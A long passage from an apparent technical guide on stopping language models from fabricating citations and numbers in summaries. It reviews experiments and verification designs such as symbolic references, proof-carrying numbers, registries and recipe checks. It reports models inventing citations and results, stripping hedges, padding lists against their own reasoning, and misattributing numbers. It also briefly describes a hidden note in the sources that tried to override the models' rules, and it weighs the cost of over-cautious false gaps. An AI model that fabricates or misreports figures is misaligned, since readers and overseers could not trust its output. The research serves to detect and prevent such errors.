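| Outcome | Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 120 | 0 of 108 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 34 of 135 (25.2%) | 0 of 60 |
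| Unsupported subtopics marked as gaps | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Missing results given a fabricated number | GPT-4o-mini | 60 of 60 (100%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| | GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 0 of 30 |
| Polished paragraphs that changed the claims | GPT-4o-mini | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| | GPT-5.2 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 (60%) |

In the first experiment, the models had to write a review of related work on six subtopics, using four real papers. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics, but the models were told to cite at least one paper for every subtopic. The researchers used three such assignments and collected 90 drafts. A program looked up every cited paper's identifier in the catalogue of the arXiv preprint server.

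Without the rules, the two models failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini invented no citations, but it covered all 60 unsupported subtopics in confident prose that cited no source. GPT-5.2 provided citations but invented a quarter of them, 34 in all. Seven of these had identifiers that do not exist, and the other 27 combined a real identifier with the wrong authors or year. It also cited 41 real papers from memory that were not among the four supplied. Jha and colleagues suggest that the stronger model fabricated more because it tried harder to meet an impossible demand for citations, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

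With the rules, neither model fabricated a citation or cited a paper from outside the supplied set, and together they marked 88 of the 90 unsupported subtopics as gaps. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because the other prompt told the models that they could use any literature they knew. The 25.2 percent therefore applies to a model allowed to write from memory, and a model told simply to summarize four papers might do better. The models also received all the rules at once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the ban on outside papers or the permission to leave a gap had more effect.

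The second experiment applied the same idea to numbers. The models received a small table of results and had to report five findings, but the table lacked the data for two of them. The missing values included a p-value, the time needed to process one image, and GPU-hours, which are similar to the running time in the example paper. Without the rules, GPT-4o-mini supplied a number for the missing values every time, and GPT-5.2 did so in 73 percent of cases. With the rules, these shares fell to 27 percent and 0. The share of fabricated numbers among all numbers in the drafts also fell, from 21 to 5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13 to 4 percent for GPT-5.2. This second measure is less exact because the program can count a rounded or rephrased value as fabricated.

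Jha and colleagues used synthetic tables in this test so that they would know every number a draft could legitimately contain, and they describe the findings as preliminary. Real papers are longer and less orderly, and their missing values are harder to notice. Even in this easy setting, GPT-4o-mini invented more than a quarter of the missing results when given the rules, so an instruction alone is not enough to keep invented numbers out of a draft. The next section describes a stronger method, in which a program inserts the numbers from a registry.

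The third experiment, also on synthetic material, tested the rule about hedges. The models received a cautious paragraph that already matched its data and had to make it "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted a revision as a failure if it added an unsupported number, added a boastful or comparative word, or removed a hedge. Without the rules, all 45 revisions failed. GPT-4o-mini added 54 boastful or comparative words and removed 96 hedges, while GPT-5.2 added 2 and removed 55. With the rules, neither model added any such words, but GPT-4o-mini still removed 29 hedges and GPT-5.2 removed 11, and about 60 percent of the revisions failed.

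Of the four rules, the one about hedges was therefore the least reliable in these tests. For the example paper, a draft might read "B averaged 3.5 points more than A in three runs on one dataset", and a polished version might read "B outperforms A by 3.5 points". The number is still right and every word is defensible, but the reader no longer knows how little evidence there is. A program can list the hedges and conditions that a revision removed, and later checks for overreach may catch some of the rest.

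In the fourth experiment, the models worked under the rules on the citation task and marked the gaps. The user then replied that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted a real citation for each. GPT-4o-mini complied on 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics (72 percent), and four of the citations it supplied were fabricated. GPT-5.2 complied on 2 of 24 (8 percent). It usually explained that it could not cite papers outside the supplied set and asked for at least one paper on each missing subtopic. Both models kept to the rules on all 60 subtopics when the researchers instead hid a note among the supplied papers saying that the restriction no longer applied. Someone who wants a gap filled should therefore add a source and run the extraction again rather than repeat the demand, which may only produce an invention.

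Models much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 now exist and may follow such rules more closely, but greater ability does not guarantee it. GPT-5.5, which is newer than both, still filled every required field in Usman's test about the missing replies. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that rewrites prompts until a model produces more unsupported content. Of the 1,000 prompts the method kept, 640 still included an instruction to use the source or to abstain if the information was insufficient. One common technique is to ask for a conclusion the evidence can't support, such as an article on regional differences in the atmosphere from a study of sea surface temperatures. A page outline can require such a conclusion by accident if someone writes it before reading the sources.

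More time to reason does not reliably help either. When Barali and Paudel let Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering prompts that set a minimum number of items, the share of lists that were too long rose from 43–47 percent to 81–83 percent. In most of the padded cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the document held too few items. Saeed and Razniewski also found that a larger reasoning budget made GPT-5-mini's articles less accurate in all four settings they compared.

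### What strict rules cost

The main objection to these rules is that they make the text thin and over-cautious. A model that may not guess could also leave out facts that the sources contain, and a page full of gap markers is unpleasant to read. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) measured both unsupported claims and withheld answers, using questions that the supplied material only partly answered. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did so on 90 percent. Adding a one-sentence instruction reduced these rates to 0 percent for Haiku and 6 percent for Llama. With the instruction, Llama also withheld an answer on 7 percent of the parts that the material did cover, while Haiku showed no such effect.

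Most of the remaining errors overstated the source material. For example, a model turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score is 6.5. An instruction to use only the sources does not prevent this, because the number is in the source and the model dropped only the qualifier. The rule about hedges addresses this directly, but the polishing experiment showed that models follow it imperfectly.

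Other results suggest that measures against invention can make models leave out more true information. Barali and Paudel added a line to their form saying that a shorter list was acceptable. On average this removed the padding caused by the minimum, but the models missed 24.3 percent of the true items, compared with 17.0 percent when the form stated no minimum. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) warns that training a model to rely on its sources can also make incomplete answers more common, and gives the example of a model that answered "First" when the full answer was "First Lady of the United States". The researchers added a separate training goal to discourage such answers.

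*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) asked six models questions without giving them any facts. Their score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.299 when the prompt allowed them to use what they remembered and 0.035 when it limited them to the supplied facts. That drop would be a serious loss of useful answers in a general question-answering service, but not in a compiled summary, which may not use remembered answers anyway. The researchers point out that the experiment can't show how many good answers the strict prompt would suppress if the right facts were present.

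The evidence therefore supports strict rules, along with a test for excessive caution. The person running the system can try it on a few papers they have already checked against the template, including some that leave lines unanswered. They can then count inventions, where the system fills in a line the paper doesn't answer, and false gaps, where it marks an answered line as unanswered. Usman included a control of this kind, in which the forms came with a transcript of the customer's call. All four of the larger commercial models filled in every field correctly in 20 of 20 trials, so their earlier refusals had depended on the missing evidence. If a system produces many false gaps, the first places to look are the extraction step and the quotation check, since the writer can't report facts that were lost before they reached it.

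A gap marker also tells the reader what to look up. Someone who reads "running time: not reported in the paper or its code" can write to the authors or decide that the detail doesn't matter, but someone who reads an invented "2.4 hours" has no reason to do either. The marker should name the missing quantity and the places already searched, because a bare "unknown" would leave the next person to repeat the search. If the same line is empty on most pages, the owner can make it optional or move the markers to a list at the end of the page, where they remain visible without interrupting the text.

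## Inserting numbers by reference to a stored record

Even under the drafting rules that Jha and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini invented more than a quarter of the missing results. Because a model can write wrong numbers, several designs have it name a stored record. Ordinary software then either fetches the number from that record or compares the model's number with it. If no record exists, the reader sees a gap or a warning instead of a plausible invented figure such as "2.4 hours".

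### Symbolic references

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, proposed this approach for language models under the name SymGen. The model receives the data as a list of named fields with their values. Wherever a value belongs in a sentence, it writes the field's name in double braces, and a parser replaces the name with the value. For the example paper, the model might write:

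`B averages {{ B.mean }} over three seeds.`

The reader sees "B averages 85.5 over three seeds", although the model never typed 85.5. If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, such as `{{ B.hours }}`, the parser can print "undefined" instead of an invented running time.

The model can include the references while writing the text (the direct method), or write ordinary prose first and then rewrite it with references (the indirect method). The indirect method uses about twice as many tokens, and GPT-3.5 did not follow it reliably, so the researchers used it only with GPT-4.

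Writing in this form could make the text worse, so they compared it with ordinary output using BLEU, a score for how much wording a text shares with a reference text. On biographies of fictional people, GPT-4 with two worked examples scored 36.8 with the direct method, 37.6 with the indirect method and 32.4 with ordinary writing. On summaries of basketball games, where the data has many more fields, the two methods did slightly worse than ordinary writing, scoring 7.0 (direct) and 8.3 (indirect) against 9.1. Depending on the model and method, up to 4 percent of the texts contained a reference that the parser could not resolve. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

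In another test, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of 167 famous scientists, including versions with altered facts that contradicted what it had learned in training, and then answered questions from them. With symbolic references, 71.8 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 69.1 percent without. When the prompt included two examples, 78.6 percent were correct with references and 79.3 percent without. The references did not clearly make these texts more accurate, perhaps because the obituaries written with references and examples left out slightly more facts.

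Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball summaries per model. The references pointed to the right field 99.8 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 99.5 percent for GPT-4. The researchers also tried adding references afterwards, by searching the finished text for each value in the data. Those references were right only 35 and 46 percent of the time, because many fields in a box score hold the same number, just as B's row has two 85.5s.

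Sixty people then checked basketball summaries for errors. In half of the summaries, they could hover over a number to see which field it came from. The researchers had created the errors by replacing a reference with another whose value differed by at most two. With the pop-ups, people took 20 percent less time and felt 5 percent more confident, but they were no more likely to spot an error. Links to the data therefore make checking faster, but a person can look at a wrong link and still accept the sentence.

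### Proof-Carrying Numbers

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model writes the numbers itself, whereas in SymGen the software inserts them. Before the reader sees a number, a program checks it against a claim, a stored fact with seven parts: ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, r, u, m⟩. Solatorio designed the format for official statistics such as a country's economic growth, but it also fits research results.

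| Part | Meaning | Entry for B's mean |
|---|---|---|
| claim_id | Identifier | b_mean |
| indicator | The quantity measured | Mean score over three seeds |
| entity | What it describes | Method B |
| time | Period or date | Year of the paper |
| r | Reference value | 85.5 |
| u | Unit | Score points |
| m | Other data, such as the dataset version | File fingerprint, table cell, 40 epochs, one dataset |

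Experimental conditions have no part of their own, so they have to go into the indicator or the last entry. An evidence record from the extraction stage already holds all this information.

The model wraps each number in a tag that names the claim:

`B averages <claim id="b_mean">85.5</claim> over three seeds.`

The program looks up b_mean, converts the typed number to the claim's unit and compares the two using one of four available rules. In the table, v is the typed number after conversion and r is the reference value.

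| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = r | For 85.5, only 85.5 passes |
| Rounded | v and r give the same result when rounded to d decimals | For 85.5 and d = 0, "86" passes |
| Alias | v × s = r for an approved multiplier s | For 12,400, "12.4K" passes |
| Tolerance | v lies within max(δ, ρ × abs(r)) of r, and the text includes a word such as "about" | For 85.5, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0, "about 86" passes but "86" does not |

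The owner sets a policy that lists the allowed rules, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them. A stricter policy can only reduce the set of numbers that pass. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and rounding to one decimal place for economic growth.

The rounding rule is looser than it looks because it rounds both numbers. With d = 0, a typed 86.4 matches a stored 85.5, since both round to 86, while a typed 85.4 fails although it is closer to the stored value. Requiring the text to show no more than d decimals prevents this. The choice of d also matters, because a policy that allows rounding to whole numbers would accept Solatorio's opening example of a harmful error, a growth rate given as 6 percent when the official figure is 5.7.

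Every number on the page ends up in one of three states:

- Verified: it has a tag and matches the named claim under the policy. The page shows a mark and the claim's source.
- Bare: it has no tag. The page shows it without a mark.
- Flagged: it has a tag, but the check failed. The page shows a warning.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the data server returned 5.69201612823412 for economic growth in the Philippines. The model wrote 5.69, and the page flagged it because the policy required an exact match.

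The program that displays the page has to decide each number's verification state. If the model could award the mark, it could put a tick beside an invented number, and a hostile instruction hidden in a source could make it do so. The display program therefore ignores any tick in the text and calculates the state from the claim and the policy. Solatorio's sample code also deletes old marks inside a tag before adding its own. A tick elsewhere in the prose could still fool a reader, so the real mark should have a form that ordinary text can't imitate.

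Solatorio proves that the marks are sound, meaning that every verified number matches a stored claim under the policy. The proof takes two lines:

1. The program marks a number as verified only after it has found a claim that the number matches under the policy.
2. Therefore, if a number carries the mark, such a claim exists.

The proof concerns the number and the claim but not the sentence around them. Suppose that the model writes:

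`B averages <claim id="b_seed3">87.0</claim>.`

The claim b_seed3 exists and its value is 87.0, so the number passes even the exact rule and gets its mark. But 87.0 is B's score on the third seed, not its average, so the sentence is false. SymGen has the same weakness, because a model can just as easily write `{{ B.seed3 }}` after "B averages". A partial remedy is for the software to print a label with the number, as in "B averages 87.0 (third seed)". This makes the contradiction visible, although the SymGen study suggests that some readers will miss it. The next section describes programs that look for such mismatches in finished text.

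Solatorio's design also depends on the model to tag its numbers, and the paper gives no figures for how often models do so. If the summary is compiled, the compiler can block publication of any page with untagged numbers, apart from dates and similar exceptions. The paper leaves derived values, such as B's lead over A, to future work.

### Registries of permitted values

A registry is a fixed list of the values the text may report, and it applies to the whole draft at once. The writing model can read the list but must not be able to change it. Otherwise it could add an invented value, such as "2.4 hours", and then report it as a registered one.

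Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, built a registry of results into a system that runs its own experiments and writes papers about them. The registry stores the mean, the standard deviation and each seed's score for every experimental condition. Software uses the registry to build the results tables, which the model receives before it writes. After the model writes a draft, a program extracts every number and looks for it among the registry entries for the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the whole document. In other sections, the program replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

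Matching by condition would stop a draft from giving A a score of 85.5, which belongs only to B, but the draft could still report 87.0 as B's mean, because 87.0 is in B's list.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related registry in SAGE, a research system built on AutoResearchClaw. Before drafting, the model gets a list of the values and comparisons it may put in tables, and an instruction to omit the "±" where nobody measured the variation. After drafting, a program checks every number in the tables against the registry and replaces any that don't match with "---". It doesn't check numbers in the prose, but it does reject drafts that contain no measured results or that name invented conditions.

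To allow for rounding, SAGE accepts any table entry within 1 percent of a registered value. If the registered value is 85.5, SAGE accepts entries from 84.645 to 86.355. That range includes 17 numbers with one decimal place, from 84.7 to 86.3, and 16 of them are wrong. Rounding to one decimal place changes a number by at most 0.05, so the tolerance of 0.855 is about 17 times as large as rounding requires.

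The other scores make this worse because the check, as Ma and colleagues describe it, compares each cell with the whole registry, not just the entries for its own condition. The example paper's six distinct scores and means are 81.0, 82.0, 83.0, 84.0, 85.5 and 87.0. Their 1 percent ranges overlap and together cover 80.19 to 87.87. Of the 77 one-decimal values in that range, 71 appear nowhere in the paper, yet the check would accept any of them as B's mean. Even if both methods' means were within 1 percent of their true values, a table could show 86.3 for B and 81.2 for A, increasing B's lead from 3.5 points to 5.1.

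Deleting numbers after the draft is complete can also introduce contradictions and damage correct values. In a SAGE paper on bacterial growth, the abstract gave a measured rate of 0.4678 per hour, but the matching table cell read "---". One table printed a ratio as "4,---×", and another showed a deleted value in bold as the best result. A model judge gave this paper 5 out of 10. Without its failure-recovery method, the same system measured nothing on that topic, and its paper scored 6 because it made no claims. In another paper, a bug in handling thousands separators turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000", and it damaged 24 correct values in a similar way before the researchers fixed it. Ma and colleagues conclude that the writer should fill table cells from the registry so that the text and tables agree.

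No published ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes) cleanly isolates the effect of either registry. The closest is Liu and colleagues' test of AutoResearchClaw on ten topics, which counted the best of three runs for each. When they removed verification, an automatic judge accepted five papers instead of three, but three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. A manual audit found no fabrication in the full system's papers. Liu and colleagues attribute the change to the registry, but their results table labels the condition "w/o Verification", so the citation checks may have been removed too. The test also can't separate the effect of the ready-made tables from that of the later rejection. Ma and colleagues' ablations test how SAGE recovers from failed experiments, not what its registry contributes.

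A registry also accepts real measurements that are useless. In one AutoResearchClaw run, eight methods that should have behaved differently all showed exactly zero bias and zero variance. The experiment had failed, but the paper passed because the zeros were real measurements.

### Number recipes

Registries and stored claims work best for numbers that are already recorded, but many useful numbers in a summary have to be calculated, including differences, ratios and averages over several studies. SymGen lets the model write a formula between the braces, such as the sum of a team's points in the first two quarters, and the parser does the arithmetic. On 200 school mathematics problems with some numbers made very large, GPT-4 solved 75 percent this way and 64 percent when it worked through the arithmetic in ordinary text.

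Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, extend this into a full check for AI agents that write papers from their own experimental results. For each number it writes, the agent also writes a recipe, a short program that calculates the number from raw data and returns it without rounding. A tag after the number names the recipe, and a one-line description states what it computes. A program reruns the recipe and accepts the number if three conditions hold:

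1. The result differs from the printed number by no more than half a unit in its last decimal place. With d decimals, the limit is ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.
2. The recipe reads at least one data file, and every file it reads is unchanged since the start of the session. Notes in prose do not count as data.
3. The recipe neither contains the printed number nor calls a rounding function.

The second condition serves the same purpose as read-only access to a registry, since it stops the agent from writing a data file and then citing it. It also means that PaperAnchor can't work directly from the text of published papers when the task is to summarize them. A program would first have to save the values from the evidence records as a data file and freeze it.

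Suppose that it has saved the example paper's six scores in this way, and that the paper defines a score as the percentage of correct answers. The recipe for B's relative reduction in errors could be:

```python
@source("b_error_cut",
        means="relative reduction in mean error, B against A (%)")
def b_error_cut():
    scores = load("records/scores.json")
    error_a = 100 - sum(scores["A"]) / len(scores["A"])
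    error_b = 100 - sum(scores["B"]) / len(scores["B"])
    return 100 * (error_a - error_b) / error_a
```

#### How well recipes find errors

Nguyen and Bagci had Claude models revise papers about ten research repositories, then randomly sampled 300 of the numbers the models had added or changed. Two models audited the sample without seeing the recipes. Both audits marked the same 13 numbers as wrong and the same 193 as right. Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of the 13 errors and wrongly flagged 24 correct numbers. Looking the numbers up among stored values caught only one error and wrongly flagged 22. Nguyen and Bagci also recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of these, and the lookup caught 3.

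The lookup failed for two reasons. The agents had calculated new results that no file contained, so correct numbers had no match. The repositories also held thousands of values, so a wrong number was often close to a stored one. The lookup was the researchers' own earlier design. A small registry organized by condition might work better.

Both errors that the recipes missed occurred because the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the text. In one case, the text reported 14 data series and the recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the correct number was 12. The false sentence about 87.0 has the same problem, because a recipe that returns B's third-seed score will confirm the number however the sentence describes it. A second reader can at least compare the description line with the sentence.

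In another experiment, Nguyen and Bagci tested when the check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 drafts with working recipes, up to six per draft, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise every draft under seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | New numbers added per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 30.6 |
| Agent may run the check | 2.96 | 9.8 |
| Program refuses edits at random | 2.71 | 12.1 |
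| Stronger model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 38.9 |
| Check runs after each edit and reports errors | 0 | 13.4 |
| Check runs before each edit and blocks errors | 0 | 12.6 |
| Software fills in numbers from the recipes | 0 | 12.8 |

An automatic check removed every planted error, while an optional one barely helped this model. Blocking edits worked no better than reporting errors and took more than twice as many turns. In the last arrangement, the agent writes a placeholder and software inserts the rounded result, as in SymGen but with a calculation behind each field. The experiment favored recipes because every planted error was on a number whose recipe was already right. Under the automatic check, agents that had to justify each number also added fewer than half as many numbers, which is a drawback or perhaps a benefit.

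*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a larger writing system in which the same researchers later used recipes. All 107 tagged numbers in one of the system's papers and all 926 in another matched their recipes. Two people audited five finished papers, two from this system and three from a single agent. They found one wrong number among 618, and it was in a single-agent paper. With so few wrong numbers in either group, the audit can't show whether the recipes made a difference. Most of the problems they found were claims broader than the evidence, such as a statement about "linear classifiers" in a study that had tested only one kind.

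### Rounding and derived numbers

B's gain over A is the difference between their means, 85.5 − 82.0 = 3.5 points. The relative reduction in errors takes two steps:

- The error rates are 100 − 82.0 = 18.0 percent for A and 100 − 85.5 = 14.5 percent for B.
- The relative reduction in errors is (18.0 − 14.5) / 18.0 = 0.1944, or 19.4 percent.

Dividing the gain by A's score gives a third figure, 4.3 percent (3.5 / 82.0). "B is 3.5 points better", "B scores 4.3 percent higher" and "B makes 19.4 percent fewer errors" are all correct, but "B is 19.4 percent better" would mislead most readers. A derived number should therefore come with its unit and the quantity it is relative to. One agent in the PaperAnchor study reported a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points, when it was 24 percentage points.

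The error rates also depend on what a score means. If 100 were not the highest possible score, the subtraction would still run, but the result would be meaningless. The record for the score needs to include the score's definition, and a program should reject any calculation that combines records with different units, metrics or datasets. Otherwise, a recipe could subtract one paper's score from another's even if they came from different tests.

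Rounding should happen once, at the end. If a program first rounded the error rates to whole numbers, B's 14.5 would become 14 or 15, depending on how it treats halves, and the reduction would be 22.2 or 16.7 percent. PaperAnchor's limit of half a unit catches most rounding mistakes, such as a 15.04 that an agent printed as 15.1. It is also much tighter than SAGE's 1 percent. For a recorded 85.5, it accepts no other number with one decimal. But it accepts both 85 and 86 as whole numbers, since each is exactly half a unit away, so the page needs a fixed rule for ties.

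The source's numbers are usually rounded too. If the unrounded means are within 0.05 of 82.0 and 85.5, B's gain is between 3.4 and 3.6 points and the reduction in errors is between 18.9 and 19.9 percent. The page can print 19.4 percent with its formula. That figure is correct for the printed scores, but its last digit may be wrong for the unrounded ones.

A derived number is also subject to the conditions of its inputs. The 19.4 percent figure is for one dataset and three runs per method, so a good record for it would list those conditions, both source records and the operation.

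### Choosing a design

Symbolic references are the simplest choice for sources that are mostly tables. Each cell already has an address and row and column headings, so software can print the digits with their label and build whole comparison tables without the model typing them. The printed numbers are only as accurate as the table conversion, so if a parser misreads 85.5 as 855, the software will print 855.

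Numbers in prose are harder to insert mechanically. A source might report "roughly 12,000 participants, more than half of them over 60", and the summary has to work that into its own sentence. It makes more sense here for the model to write the number in a tag and a program to compare it with the record, as in Proof-Carrying Numbers. Exact matching is a good default, with rounding to a stated number of decimals where necessary. Solatorio's tolerance rule requires a word like "about" when the text differs from the record, but no rule requires one when the record is approximate. The record should therefore store the source's "roughly", and the program should check that the sentence keeps it.

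Where the sources include raw results, recipes are worth the extra work because they let the writer check the paper's averages as well as the summary's. A recalculated average will sometimes differ from the published one. If the stored scores give a mean of 85.3 and the paper printed 85.5, the page should report both figures and their sources, since silently choosing one would hide the conflict. Most collections contain tables, prose and data, and a single page can use all three methods as long as every number is linked to its own record or recipe.

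## Checking numbers after the text is written

Software can insert a number or compare it with a record only if the writer has linked the two. Many summaries are ordinary prose without such links, and even a linked number can appear in a false sentence, such as "B averages 87.0". A check on finished text therefore has to identify what each number describes. The simplest check skips this step and only searches the sources for the number.

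### Why finding the number is not enough

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of solar cells that a model compiles from published papers. A program searches the paper's PDF for each value the model extracts and deletes any value it can't find. It accepts the same number written differently, such as "0.213" for 21.3 percent or "548" millivolts for 0.548 volts. It also accepts a rounded whole number, so "21%" anywhere in a paper would let an invented 21.4 percent through.

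For the example paper, this check would catch the invented 2.4 hours. But like any rule based on printed numbers, it would accept the false average of 87.0 and reject the correct lead of 3.5 points.

To measure how serious this weakness is, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 18 papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments for a public benchmark, and checked 256 numbers by hand against the files the agents had saved.

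| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A saved result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 211 numbers that reported results, 53 had no proper support, and 47 of those (89 percent) were misattributions. The researchers deliberately included many numbers in the sample that their checker had approved. After weighting to represent the papers as a whole, misattributions made up 81 percent of the numbers without proper support.

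One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the matching log line recorded that one step took 1.57 seconds. Some numbers described as averages over seeds came from a single seed, the same mistake as in "B averages 87.0". Some of the six numbers labelled "not found" came from earlier literature, and others may be values that an agent calculated while writing and never saved, so a number with this label is not necessarily fabricated.

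Searching for the value alone accepted 87 percent of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95 percent in the other. As in the repositories that Nguyen and Bagci studied, the files held so many values that almost any number matched something. To confirm this without human labels, the researchers also searched for decoys, which were deliberately wrong values, and about 88 percent of them also matched.

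The labels look fairly reliable. Two members of the research team agreed on 93.8 percent of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although this figure includes four labels that one of them corrected after a review against the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier answers, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the study may undercount misattributions.

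### A checker that compares the surrounding words

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a reported number with the words attached to each stored value. Its six steps use no language model, so it gives the same result every time.

1. Extract the numbers. The program reads the paper's typesetting code and takes each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips other whole numbers, because most are counts, indices or years. For a number in prose, it keeps the surrounding 160 characters as context. For a number in a table, it keeps the row label, column header and caption.
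2. Index the evidence. The program collects the numbers in the result files, along with the words that identify each one, such as the chain of names leading to it in a data file or the rest of its line in a log. It marks numbers from bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 values, and leaves them out of the scoring.
3. Match the values. A stored value u matches a reported value v with d decimals if they differ by no more than ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages the program also tries 100 × u, so 8.04 percent matches 0.0804.
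4. Score the context. Let C be the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words attached to a matching entry. The score is `|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)`, where the bars mean the number of words in a set. Shared words raise the score, and a long, generic entry lowers it. The best-scoring match counts.
5. Test the decoys. The program keeps the context but replaces the number with ten wrong values, which lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place above and below it. It then calculates p = (1 + n) / 11, where n is the number of decoys that score at least as high as the reported number.
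6. Give a verdict. A number is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, which means that it beat every decoy. It is "untraced" if nothing outside the bulk data matches its value, and "unattributed" in all other cases.

The researchers fixed both thresholds before labelling any numbers. They made one correction afterwards, when they noticed that the index of evidence contained the papers' own text. An index that includes the text under review can support any number in it. For the same reason, the index for a compiled wiki must leave out the wiki's own pages.

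### The score on the example paper

Suppose the example paper also had a saved result file, and a summary states, "Method B has a mean test accuracy of 87.0." The words around the number give C = {method, b, mean, accuracy, test}. The table shows how three entries in the file would score against this sentence.

| Stored value | Words attached to it | Words shared with C | Words in C or E | Score |
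|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.5 | results, b, mean, accuracy | 3 | 6 | 3 / (√6 × √5) = 0.55 |
| 87.0 | results, b, seed, 3, accuracy | 2 | 8 | 2 / (√8 × √5) = 0.32 |
| 82.0 | results, a, mean, accuracy | 2 | 7 | 2 / (√7 × √5) = 0.34 |

The correct entry scores highest, but the checker excludes it because its value, 85.5, doesn't match the 87.0 in the sentence. That leaves only the entry for the third seed, whose score of 0.32 is well above the threshold of 0.12. The decoys run from 86.0 to 88.0 in steps of 0.2, and none matches a stored value, so they all score 0 and the checker certifies the false sentence.

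Comparing the reported number with decoys would have caught the error only by luck. If B's true mean had been 86.4, that decoy would have scored 0.55, better than the reported number. B's actual mean is too far from the reported number to be among the decoys. The sentence would also pass with 82.0, A's mean.

Small differences in wording also affect the score. If the summary said "averages" instead of "mean", the entry for B's mean would share only two words with the summary, and its score would fall to 0.34, barely above the 0.32 for the third seed. A short list of synonyms would fix this case.

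A further rule would stop both false sentences by making the program search by description before it looks at the value. The program would score every entry against the sentence's description, find B's mean of 85.5 at the top, and reject any other number. A stricter version would require the method, statistic and dataset to match, so that an entry for one seed could never support a mean, however many other words the entry and the sentence shared. The published tests don't include either rule. Both would probably reject some correct numbers, because authors often use different names for the same thing in their text and their files.

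*MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of reports written from tables, looks up the quantity a claim describes before checking the number. A model turns each numerical claim into a question, and three other models write and run database queries to answer it. The claim passes if at least two of the answers are within 1 percent of the claimed value. A correct query for B's mean would return 85.5, so 87.0 would fail, even though the tolerance is as loose as SAGE's. It makes sense to hide the claimed value from the models that write the queries, which might otherwise search for it.

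Arithmetic can catch misattributions as well. Under standard light, a solar cell's efficiency in percent equals its current density times its voltage times its fill factor, divided by 100. Shabih and colleagues calculate this value for each record and delete any record whose reported efficiency differs from it by more than 0.2 percentage points. Papers often describe several cells, and this rule catches records that combine real values from different cells. Only 82.2 percent of 40,640 older records compiled by hand satisfied the rule, perhaps partly because some held averages. In the example paper, the equivalent rule is that a mean must equal the average of its three scores, which rules out 87.0.

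*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applies eleven such rules to published papers, including checks on table totals, differences, ratios and percentages that should add up to 100. Two models from different companies first extract the numbers independently, quoting at least eight consecutive words of the paper for each number. A program does the arithmetic only if both models and a further reading give the same number. These rules work best on a paper or record that contains all the parts of a calculation. They can't detect errors that are consistent with each other, such as the false 87.0 and a 5.0-point lead calculated from it.

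### What the checker gets right and what it misses

The checker certified 85 of the 211 reported results, and 78 of those 85 (92 percent) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set aside eight papers until the rules were final, and on those papers 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

| Rule | Certified | Traceable | Precision | Recall | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 87.4% |
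| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 71.7% |
| Context score, no decoy test | 103 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 18.9% |
| Decoy test, no minimum score | 120 | 104 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| Full checker | 85 | 78 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 1.3% |

The last column uses a separate decoy, seven units above the reported number, that does not affect the verdict. The recall figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use because the sample contains so many certified numbers. After weighting, the full checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers.

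The context score accounts for most of the reduction in misattribution. Adding the decoy test lowers recall on the labelled numbers without improving precision, but it cuts the share of wrong values accepted from 18.9 to 1.3 percent (last column). The labelled sample could hardly show this benefit because the agents rarely reported values that were missing from their files. The test is worth keeping because a summary written partly from a model's memory may contain more such values.

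A number that fails the check is still more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 126 results that the checker didn't certify, 80 were traceable. The researchers looked into 37 of these misses:

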